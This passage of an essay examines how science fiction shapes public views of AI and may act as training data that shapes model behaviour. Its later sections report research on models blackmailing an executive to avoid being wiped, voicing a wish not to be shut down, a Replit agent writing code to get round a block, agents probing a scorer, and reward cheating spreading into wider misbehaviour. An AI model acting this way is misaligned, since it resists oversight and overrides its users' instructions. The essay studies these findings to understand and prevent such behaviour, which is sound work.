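Stories could affect decisions without changing public opinion much if they influenced the people who build AI. Osawa and colleagues mention that iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Asimov's book, and that Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, has credited several novels with influencing his work. A robot charter at Chiba University in Japan and another in South Korea refer to the Three Laws. But these examples come from people who were glad to mention their reading, and borrowing a name doesn't necessarily mean borrowing the ideas, since the Roomba doesn't apply Asimov's laws.

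The Royal Society report mentions more systematic work by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard on what AI researchers read. Their early qualitative research indicated that science fiction had a "significant and distributed" influence on the field and might contribute to its lack of diversity. For a long time, much science fiction was aimed at teenage boys, so a profession that recruits through a shared love of it could put other people off. The report recommends a large survey to find out how much this reading affects researchers' career choices, research and ethical thinking.

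Journalists have relied on *The Terminator* in particular. According to the report, many British newspapers and news sites illustrate articles on AI safety with a terminator because editors short of time use familiar, dramatic pictures. The film also appears in headlines, such as IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, for an article about a survey that included questions on driverless cars and household robots. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, told Scientific American that every article about its early work on AI risk had a terminator in it.

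The picture leaves out Skynet, the part of the film closest to what researchers worry about. Skynet, which has no face, decides to attack humanity, and the metal skeleton only carries out a task. Shown alone, the skeleton with its red eyes suggests that the danger is a robot that hates people. Readers who find the skeleton silly may dismiss an article about computers that people can't switch off.

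Paul Scharre, an American expert on military technology, has wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence institute, quotes him and agrees that the films' influence has been large and mostly negative. Young and Carpenter's results suggest that people would still be afraid. Few of their respondents mentioned science fiction in explaining their opposition, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

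In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter points out that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and international policy but rarely observe policy being made. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events to see how they used science fiction. The best-known cases at the top of government are anecdotes, though two are quite detailed.

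In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016). The film led Reagan to ask the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could really happen. The general checked with people who had examined real machines and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The following year Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

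Forty years later, Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden wasn't already concerned about AI, the film had given him more to worry about. Biden had also been meeting scientists and company heads about AI, so he might well have signed the same order without seeing the film.

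### Can a story be evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake even to start a discussion of AI with a film. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he says that when he brings up advanced AI, people often ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*. They treat the film as a past case they can learn from, even though they usually don't believe it. An author made up everything in it, so it provides no data about what machines do.

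Yudkowsky also thinks a film distorts the judgment of people who reject it as a forecast. Psychologists have found that people who start from an arbitrary number when estimating something tend to stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Someone who starts from *The Terminator* may similarly imagine fewer killer robots, or nicer ones, and never consider a future without robots.

Storytellers also have to settle details that a forecaster would leave open. Suppose a plot depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance. The chance of all five happening is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A sixth such event would halve that chance, but the extra detail might make the story more convincing.

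This argument also works against people who dismiss a risk because it sounds like science fiction. If HAL is not evidence about whether real computers will resist being switched off, Omohundro's argument about the chess robot has to be judged on its merits.

In *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, Hermann (2020) urges caution for a different reason: artificial minds in fiction serve the drama and often work as metaphors. A robot that longs for freedom makes a good character because audiences recognise the longing, and it may stand for a worker, a woman or a slave. If Radius is a portrait of a revolutionary leader, audiences can learn about revolutions from his wish to rule, but very little about machines.

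But a story can be a metaphor and still contain an argument about machines. The humanoids' directive has the same problem whether Williamson was thinking of the atomic bomb, his crib or robots.

Defenders of fiction compare stories like this one to thought experiments. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than either stone because it is heavier. He could expose the contradiction without dropping anything. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014) that fiction can also teach people by setting up situations that make certain features of the world easier to see.

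In "Runaround", the robot Speedy gets stuck because of the relative strengths Asimov gives the Laws of Robotics. Even a fictional case like this can show that two sensible instructions may combine to produce useless behaviour, but it can't show how often real machines will do this.

One test of whether a plot works as a thought experiment is whether another author starting from the same premises would have to reach the same result. The humanoids mostly pass, since their directive would lead them to take Underhill's tools whoever wrote the story. Ava's treatment of Caleb fails, because Garland could have had her open the door for him without changing anything that came before. AM's hatred also fails, since nothing about a war computer requires it. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to Ava and AM, but it is much weaker against the humanoids, because readers can check the reasoning.

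Even a good thought experiment relies on the author's guess about how people would react. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose to measure those reactions instead, by simulating a future technology, assigning people at random to different versions of it, and recording what they think and do. The three had earlier worked on the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people decided whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. They admit there are serious doubts about the validity of this kind of research, and want scientists to limit which technologies they study and make the simulations more immersive. The method could show how people would treat a humanoid that wouldn't let them drive, but not whether anyone would build one, because the experimenters decide how it behaves, just as Williamson did.

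### Asking for more hopeful stories

Some organisations want to change the stories. The Future of Life Institute has run a contest in which teams invent futures with friendly AI. One entry has an AI that distributes goods fairly, and another has AI systems that argue for peace. The institute and Hollywood, Health & Society also support the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. Javorsky says that people can't steer towards a good future if they never imagine one. Nina Beguš, a researcher at Berkeley, wants fiction that considers machines "for what they are" instead of using them to represent our worst fears.

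The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, goes further by calling for more varied portrayals to "secure public confidence" in AI. It contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese comics. But Japanese respondents have not been consistently more positive about robots than Western ones, so Doraemon is weak evidence that gentler characters produce more confidence.

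The report is more cautious and concludes that trying to control public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable". Control isn't achievable partly because a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, and because studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes. Even the winning script in the first Blue Sky contest, set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, includes a murder.

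The history of nuclear power suggests why controlling these stories might not be desirable. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still citing this as an inflated claim decades later. Some of the experts who contributed to the report thought that frightening stories had helped by making the industry take safety seriously. A campaign to replace the fear with optimism might have left reactors more dangerous, though we can't be sure, because the industry also had real accidents to learn from.

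The report recommends drawing on a wider range of authors, being honest about uncertainty and giving the public more chances to discuss AI with researchers. These steps are easier to defend than a campaign to build confidence in AI, because whether AI deserves confidence depends on what the systems do and who controls them. Stories that reassured or frightened people regardless of those facts would be equally misleading.

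Cave and colleagues suggest testing whether people would feel less powerless if stories let them imagine taking part in the development of AI. In their survey, 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one explained, "Who is going to ask me?" A film might make that person feel more involved, but the feeling would be mistaken if companies and governments still didn't consult the public.

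## When the stories become training data for AI systems

Most people have no say in how companies build AI, but their writing may still influence it. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous collections of text that include novels, screenplays, film reviews and fans' arguments about HAL. A model trained on this text may one day handle a company's email, including a message saying that someone plans to shut the model down. If threatened computers in its training text usually fight back, the model may do the same.

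Alex Turner, an AI researcher, set out this idea in 2025 under the name *self-fulfilling misalignment*. It is the hypothesis that text describing badly behaved AI, used as training data, makes AI systems behave badly. (An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues things that its developers and users don't want.)

### How a model continues a scene

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a text, in a stage called *pretraining*. The training program gives the model a passage, such as the first half of a sentence, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. After pretraining on hundreds of billions of words, the model can continue a recipe, a sonnet or a thriller.

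Such a model isn't yet an assistant. If someone types a question, it might continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore add *post-training*, in which they show the model examples of helpful conversations and reward its better answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) credits Marks and colleagues with a theory that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and post-training brings out one of them and refines it into the assistant.

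The model can still play other parts. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the training text as a stock of character types and plots that a chatbot draws on to continue a conversation. Love triangles are common in fiction, so a conversation that starts to resemble one can lead the chatbot to play the rejected lover. It could likewise play a threatened computer if the conversation resembles the start of a film about one.

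To illustrate why the setting matters with invented numbers, suppose that threatened computers fight back in 80% of the thrillers in a model's training text but only 5% of the business documents. If an email about a shutdown seems 10% likely to come from a thriller and 90% likely to come from a business document, a model that simply imitates its training text will resist with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 13%. If the email also includes a guilty secret and a deadline, so that it seems 70% likely to come from a thriller, the probability of resistance rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 58%. The model can resist without fearing death or having a goal that depends on staying switched on.

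### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a test in which models from several companies read and answered a fictional organisation's email. In one version, the model had the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the organisation was about to wipe the model, and that Kyle, who was in charge of the wipe, was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose Kyle unless he called it off. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

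In one response that chose blackmail, the stated reason was that a decommissioned model could no longer serve American interests. The same reasoning would apply to Omohundro's chess robot, so instrumental convergence is a rival explanation. But people have been publishing that argument for years, so a model could also be copying it.

### A gap in the training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical post from the same company, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It considers three explanations: safety training might have rewarded this kind of behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have left a gap. The researchers mostly accept the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, so it included very few examples of how a model should behave when it can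 send emails and take other actions by itself.

They suggest that in that gap, Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI. They think it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

There is some evidence for the gap. When Anthropic put a smaller model through a reduced version of its safety training, the rate of bad behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which may mean that training on chats can teach a model only so much. The researchers also found that further training with rewards improved the models' conduct, which they take as evidence that rewards didn't cause the bad behaviour. But that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it is weak evidence about the side effects of training a model to write software. Neither result shows where the fallback behaviour came from.

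Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation," a description that covers essays and news articles as well as fiction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned stories specifically. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, an online essay named after the term for ideas that make themselves come true, quotes him on the many stories of AI rebellion in models' training text.

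The most direct evidence that Claude was playing a part comes from a test that gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, although it still misbehaved fairly often. Post-training had apparently attached good conduct partly to the character called Claude. However, the researchers picked the other names at random, so the result doesn't show which character the model was playing under those names. Calling the AI HAL in some trials and Atom in others would test the science fiction theory better.

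### Training on better stories

If stories about AIs behaving badly are part of the problem, stories about AIs behaving well might help. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how Claude should think and behave. The researchers gave it to a model that had only been through pretraining and had the model write stories about a superintelligent AI that follows the constitution. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of one), followed by ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained only on the chats, although the researchers hadn't designed the stories to cover blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

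Another batch of about 12,000 stories focused on what the researchers call good "mental health". The AI characters set boundaries, deal with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes what is going on in their minds. When the researchers added these stories to other training documents, bad behaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

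Anthropic reported its largest improvement from this approach after training a model on a large set of stories combined with other documents about the constitution, which were written to look like blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Not all of that drop can be credited to fiction. The drop also doesn't show that fiction caused the blackmail, since training on stories can correct a behavior that had another cause.

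### Good examples and good reasons

Showing Claude examples of an AI resisting temptation, the obvious remedy, helped surprisingly little. The researchers produced about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI gets an opportunity to misbehave, much like those in the tests, and doesn't take it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its average rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%.

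The researchers then produced new examples by giving the model extra instructions to think carefully about matters such as honesty and the role of AI as it wrote its responses. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts still resisted, but it also reasoned about its ethical obligations. Training on the best version of these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

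A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the AI in them faces no temptation and only advises a user who has a dilemma. In one, the person responsible for a power grid's computer security asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was about 19 times as high.

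Claude's better behavior doesn't show that it understood the reasons, as a Kantian might hope, because the reasons were also text to imitate. A model that trains on them may learn that the assistant is a scrupulous character and play that character, much as it might otherwise play HAL. The researchers found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answers somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which is a sign of separation between the model and the character it plays.

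Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. The result is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on similar scenarios. It almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't thought of.

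### Four models with different reading

Anthropic's researchers further trained models that had already learned from the internet. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead controlled what models learned about AI during pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, much smaller than the leading commercial models. One learned from ordinary internet text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs making bad choices in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs making good ones.

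The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. This question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control. The artificial documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

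The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column gives that share after all four models went through the same post-training, with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
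| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Filtering made a clear difference, so something in ordinary writing about AI was pushing the model towards bad choices. The good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to the held-back questions and lasted through post-training. Training on them lowered average scores in tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

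The bad examples support the hypothesis less strongly. They raised the rate by only six points, to about what random guessing would give, and made no difference on the held-back questions. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen many examples of it. If so, removing every villain from a model's training text could be a mistake.

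Timing also matters. When the researchers added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, misaligned choices on the held-back questions rose to between 60% and 68%. Post-training reduced this to 38%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model, so some of the harm lasted. Existing novels and film reviews are scattered throughout a model's training text, more like the arrangement that did no lasting harm. But nobody has a good explanation for the difference, so assuming that old stories are harmless would be rash.

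Two collections of fiction meant as good examples helped much less than documents about specific high-stakes choices, though some of those documents were themselves short science fiction. For one collection, the researchers added AI characters to old books, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol.

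One likely reason is that those documents closely resembled the test questions. Another is that much of a novel describes scenery and other characters, and Huck's companion rarely has to decide whether to deceive its makers. The models may also have been too small to apply what they learned from a story about a raft to questions about designing a successor. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because the models were more capable or because the narrators explained the characters' reasoning.

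### Fiction or essays?

Neither group measured the effect of existing science fiction separately from that of other writing about AI. Anthropic added new stories but didn't remove old ones. Tice and colleagues filtered out general discussion of AI together with negative passages about characters such as HAL, so the improvement could have come from removing the passages about fictional characters, the news or the essays on AI risk. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without stories about AI and one without nonfiction about its dangers.

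The closest existing evidence is from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied influence functions to several answers from an early AI assistant with 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much more or less likely a model would be to give a certain answer if a certain passage had counted slightly more in its training.

In one answer, the assistant said it didn't want anyone to shut it down and that it enjoyed living and learning. The training passages that most influenced this answer were largely science fiction about AIs that behave like living things, often with some wish to survive, though one was about a human's survival instinct. In two other answers, the assistant planned to defend a paperclip factory against attempts to close it and said it wanted to gain power and resources. The most influential passages for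 these answers came almost entirely from articles about the dangers of AI, including one that explained why a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its off switch.

So the model's wish to live may have come from fiction, and its plans for power from people warning about AI. The evidence is a handful of answers from an old model, and the method estimates how different training data would have changed them without retraining the model. The researchers found no influential passages about complex planning, which is some evidence against the idea that the model had worked out for itself why survival would be useful. But they point out that an ability to plan might come from so many passages that none would stand out.

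### Stories without any machines

A model may also learn how to behave from characters who aren't machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training two language models on short stories with only human characters. In one set, a helpful character gives good advice about spreadsheets, but her body language suggests that she dislikes them. After training, the assistant was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task, a preference that nobody in the stories states. In another set, normally helpful characters give harmful advice under certain conditions, and the assistant learned to do the same in ordinary conversations.

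The assistant learned most from characters who resembled it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, it more often adopted the helpful characters' habits. It also took more from characters linked to elite universities than from otherwise identical characters linked to less famous ones, even though the universities played no part in the stories.

If the same is true of fictional machines, HAL, who is courteous and useful until he starts killing people, could be a worse influence than the Terminator. That would also help explain why Huck's AI companion did so little good, since it often wasn't the main character and had a very different life from a chatbot's. But these experiments used thousands of similar stories at the end of a model's training, so each lesson had far more weight than a single novel would among the rest of the internet.

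### The case for blaming later training

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had to consider whether its scenario might teach models to rebel. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which appeared before either of the 2026 studies, argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude has learned from many stories about robots, but it mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be. It even seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet don't share.

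The group is more worried about training that rewards models for completing difficult tasks. Its example is an AI agent on the programming platform Replit that tried to edit a file its users had told it to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get round the block and then tried to persuade the users to make the change. An agent that has learned to value success may treat instructions as obstacles, even without a villain to imitate. Similarly, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

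The group also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats at tasks. The training made Claude cheat more, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. Such documents would be a tiny part of ordinary pretraining data, so they should matter even less there.

Kutasov and colleagues could accept much of this, since they blame a gap in post-training for the blackmail. The remaining disagreement is about what a model does in situations its post-training doesn't cover. A reader commenting on the group's article suggested that a model in unfamiliar situations goes back to playing characters from pretraining. Results from Tice and colleagues also suggest that pretraining can have lasting effects, although their post-training was much simpler than a large company's and wasn't aimed at deception or the pursuit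 of power.

The two kinds of training can also combine to cause a problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses training documents to teach models compassion for animals, summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models that learned to get high scores by cheating went on to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Rewards had taught the models to cheat, but the misbehaviour spread because of what the models had learned about the sort of character who cheats.

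### Rules and role models from fiction

Stories about bad machines can also be useful as warnings. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall moments from 824 works, mostly fiction, in which an AI or robot makes an important decision. The model generated alternatives to each decision, then rules that would prevent the bad choices and allow the good ones.

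People judged the possible answers to 51 of the resulting questions. The fictional machines' decisions matched these judgments 21.2% of the time. A modern language model's answers matched them 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when its prompt included rules drawn from the stories. In a version of the test that tried to push the model into bad answers, the rules raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%.

The low score for fiction mostly reflects what makes a good plot, and the high one doesn't prove that language models are safe. Most people can see that Skynet shouldn't launch its missiles, and recognising the better answer in a list is easier than resisting temptation while doing a job. Claude understood that its threat to Kyle was blackmail and made it anyway. The questions also depend on the model's memory of the stories, which is sometimes wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks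 to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it sees people as a threat. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the error but argue that a question can be a good test even if it gets the plot wrong.

Rules drawn from stories about conflict can reproduce that conflict. The rule from *R.U.R.* reads, "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Radius, whom the managers could send to the stamping mill at any time, might have thought this exception permitted a lot of violence. The researchers have a language model look for such problems and amend the rules.

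In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic encourages Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that can differ from humans and from the AIs in stories. Anthropic also trains Claude on stories about AIs it would like Claude to resemble. The two aims are compatible, but the second relies on the same tendency to imitate characters that Anthropic blames for the blackmail.

Other people want to add stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data. The AI Futures Project argues that self-fulfilling misalignment, if real, is good news, because a million such stories should then have the opposite effect. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions an organisation that received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". The article also describes two ways to handle stories about badly behaved AIs. Developers can filter them out, which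 works only if they catch about 90% of them, or label some as bad during training so that the model learns to recognise others like them.

If the results from Tice and colleagues hold for larger models, a publisher would do better to commission stories about hard decisions than stories about cheerful companions. It would also have to decide what a well-behaved AI does. Jack Williamson's humanoids, for example, would approve of stories in which machines take away people's tools to keep them safe. Tice and colleagues warn that any technique for shaping a model's values would work for people with bad values too.
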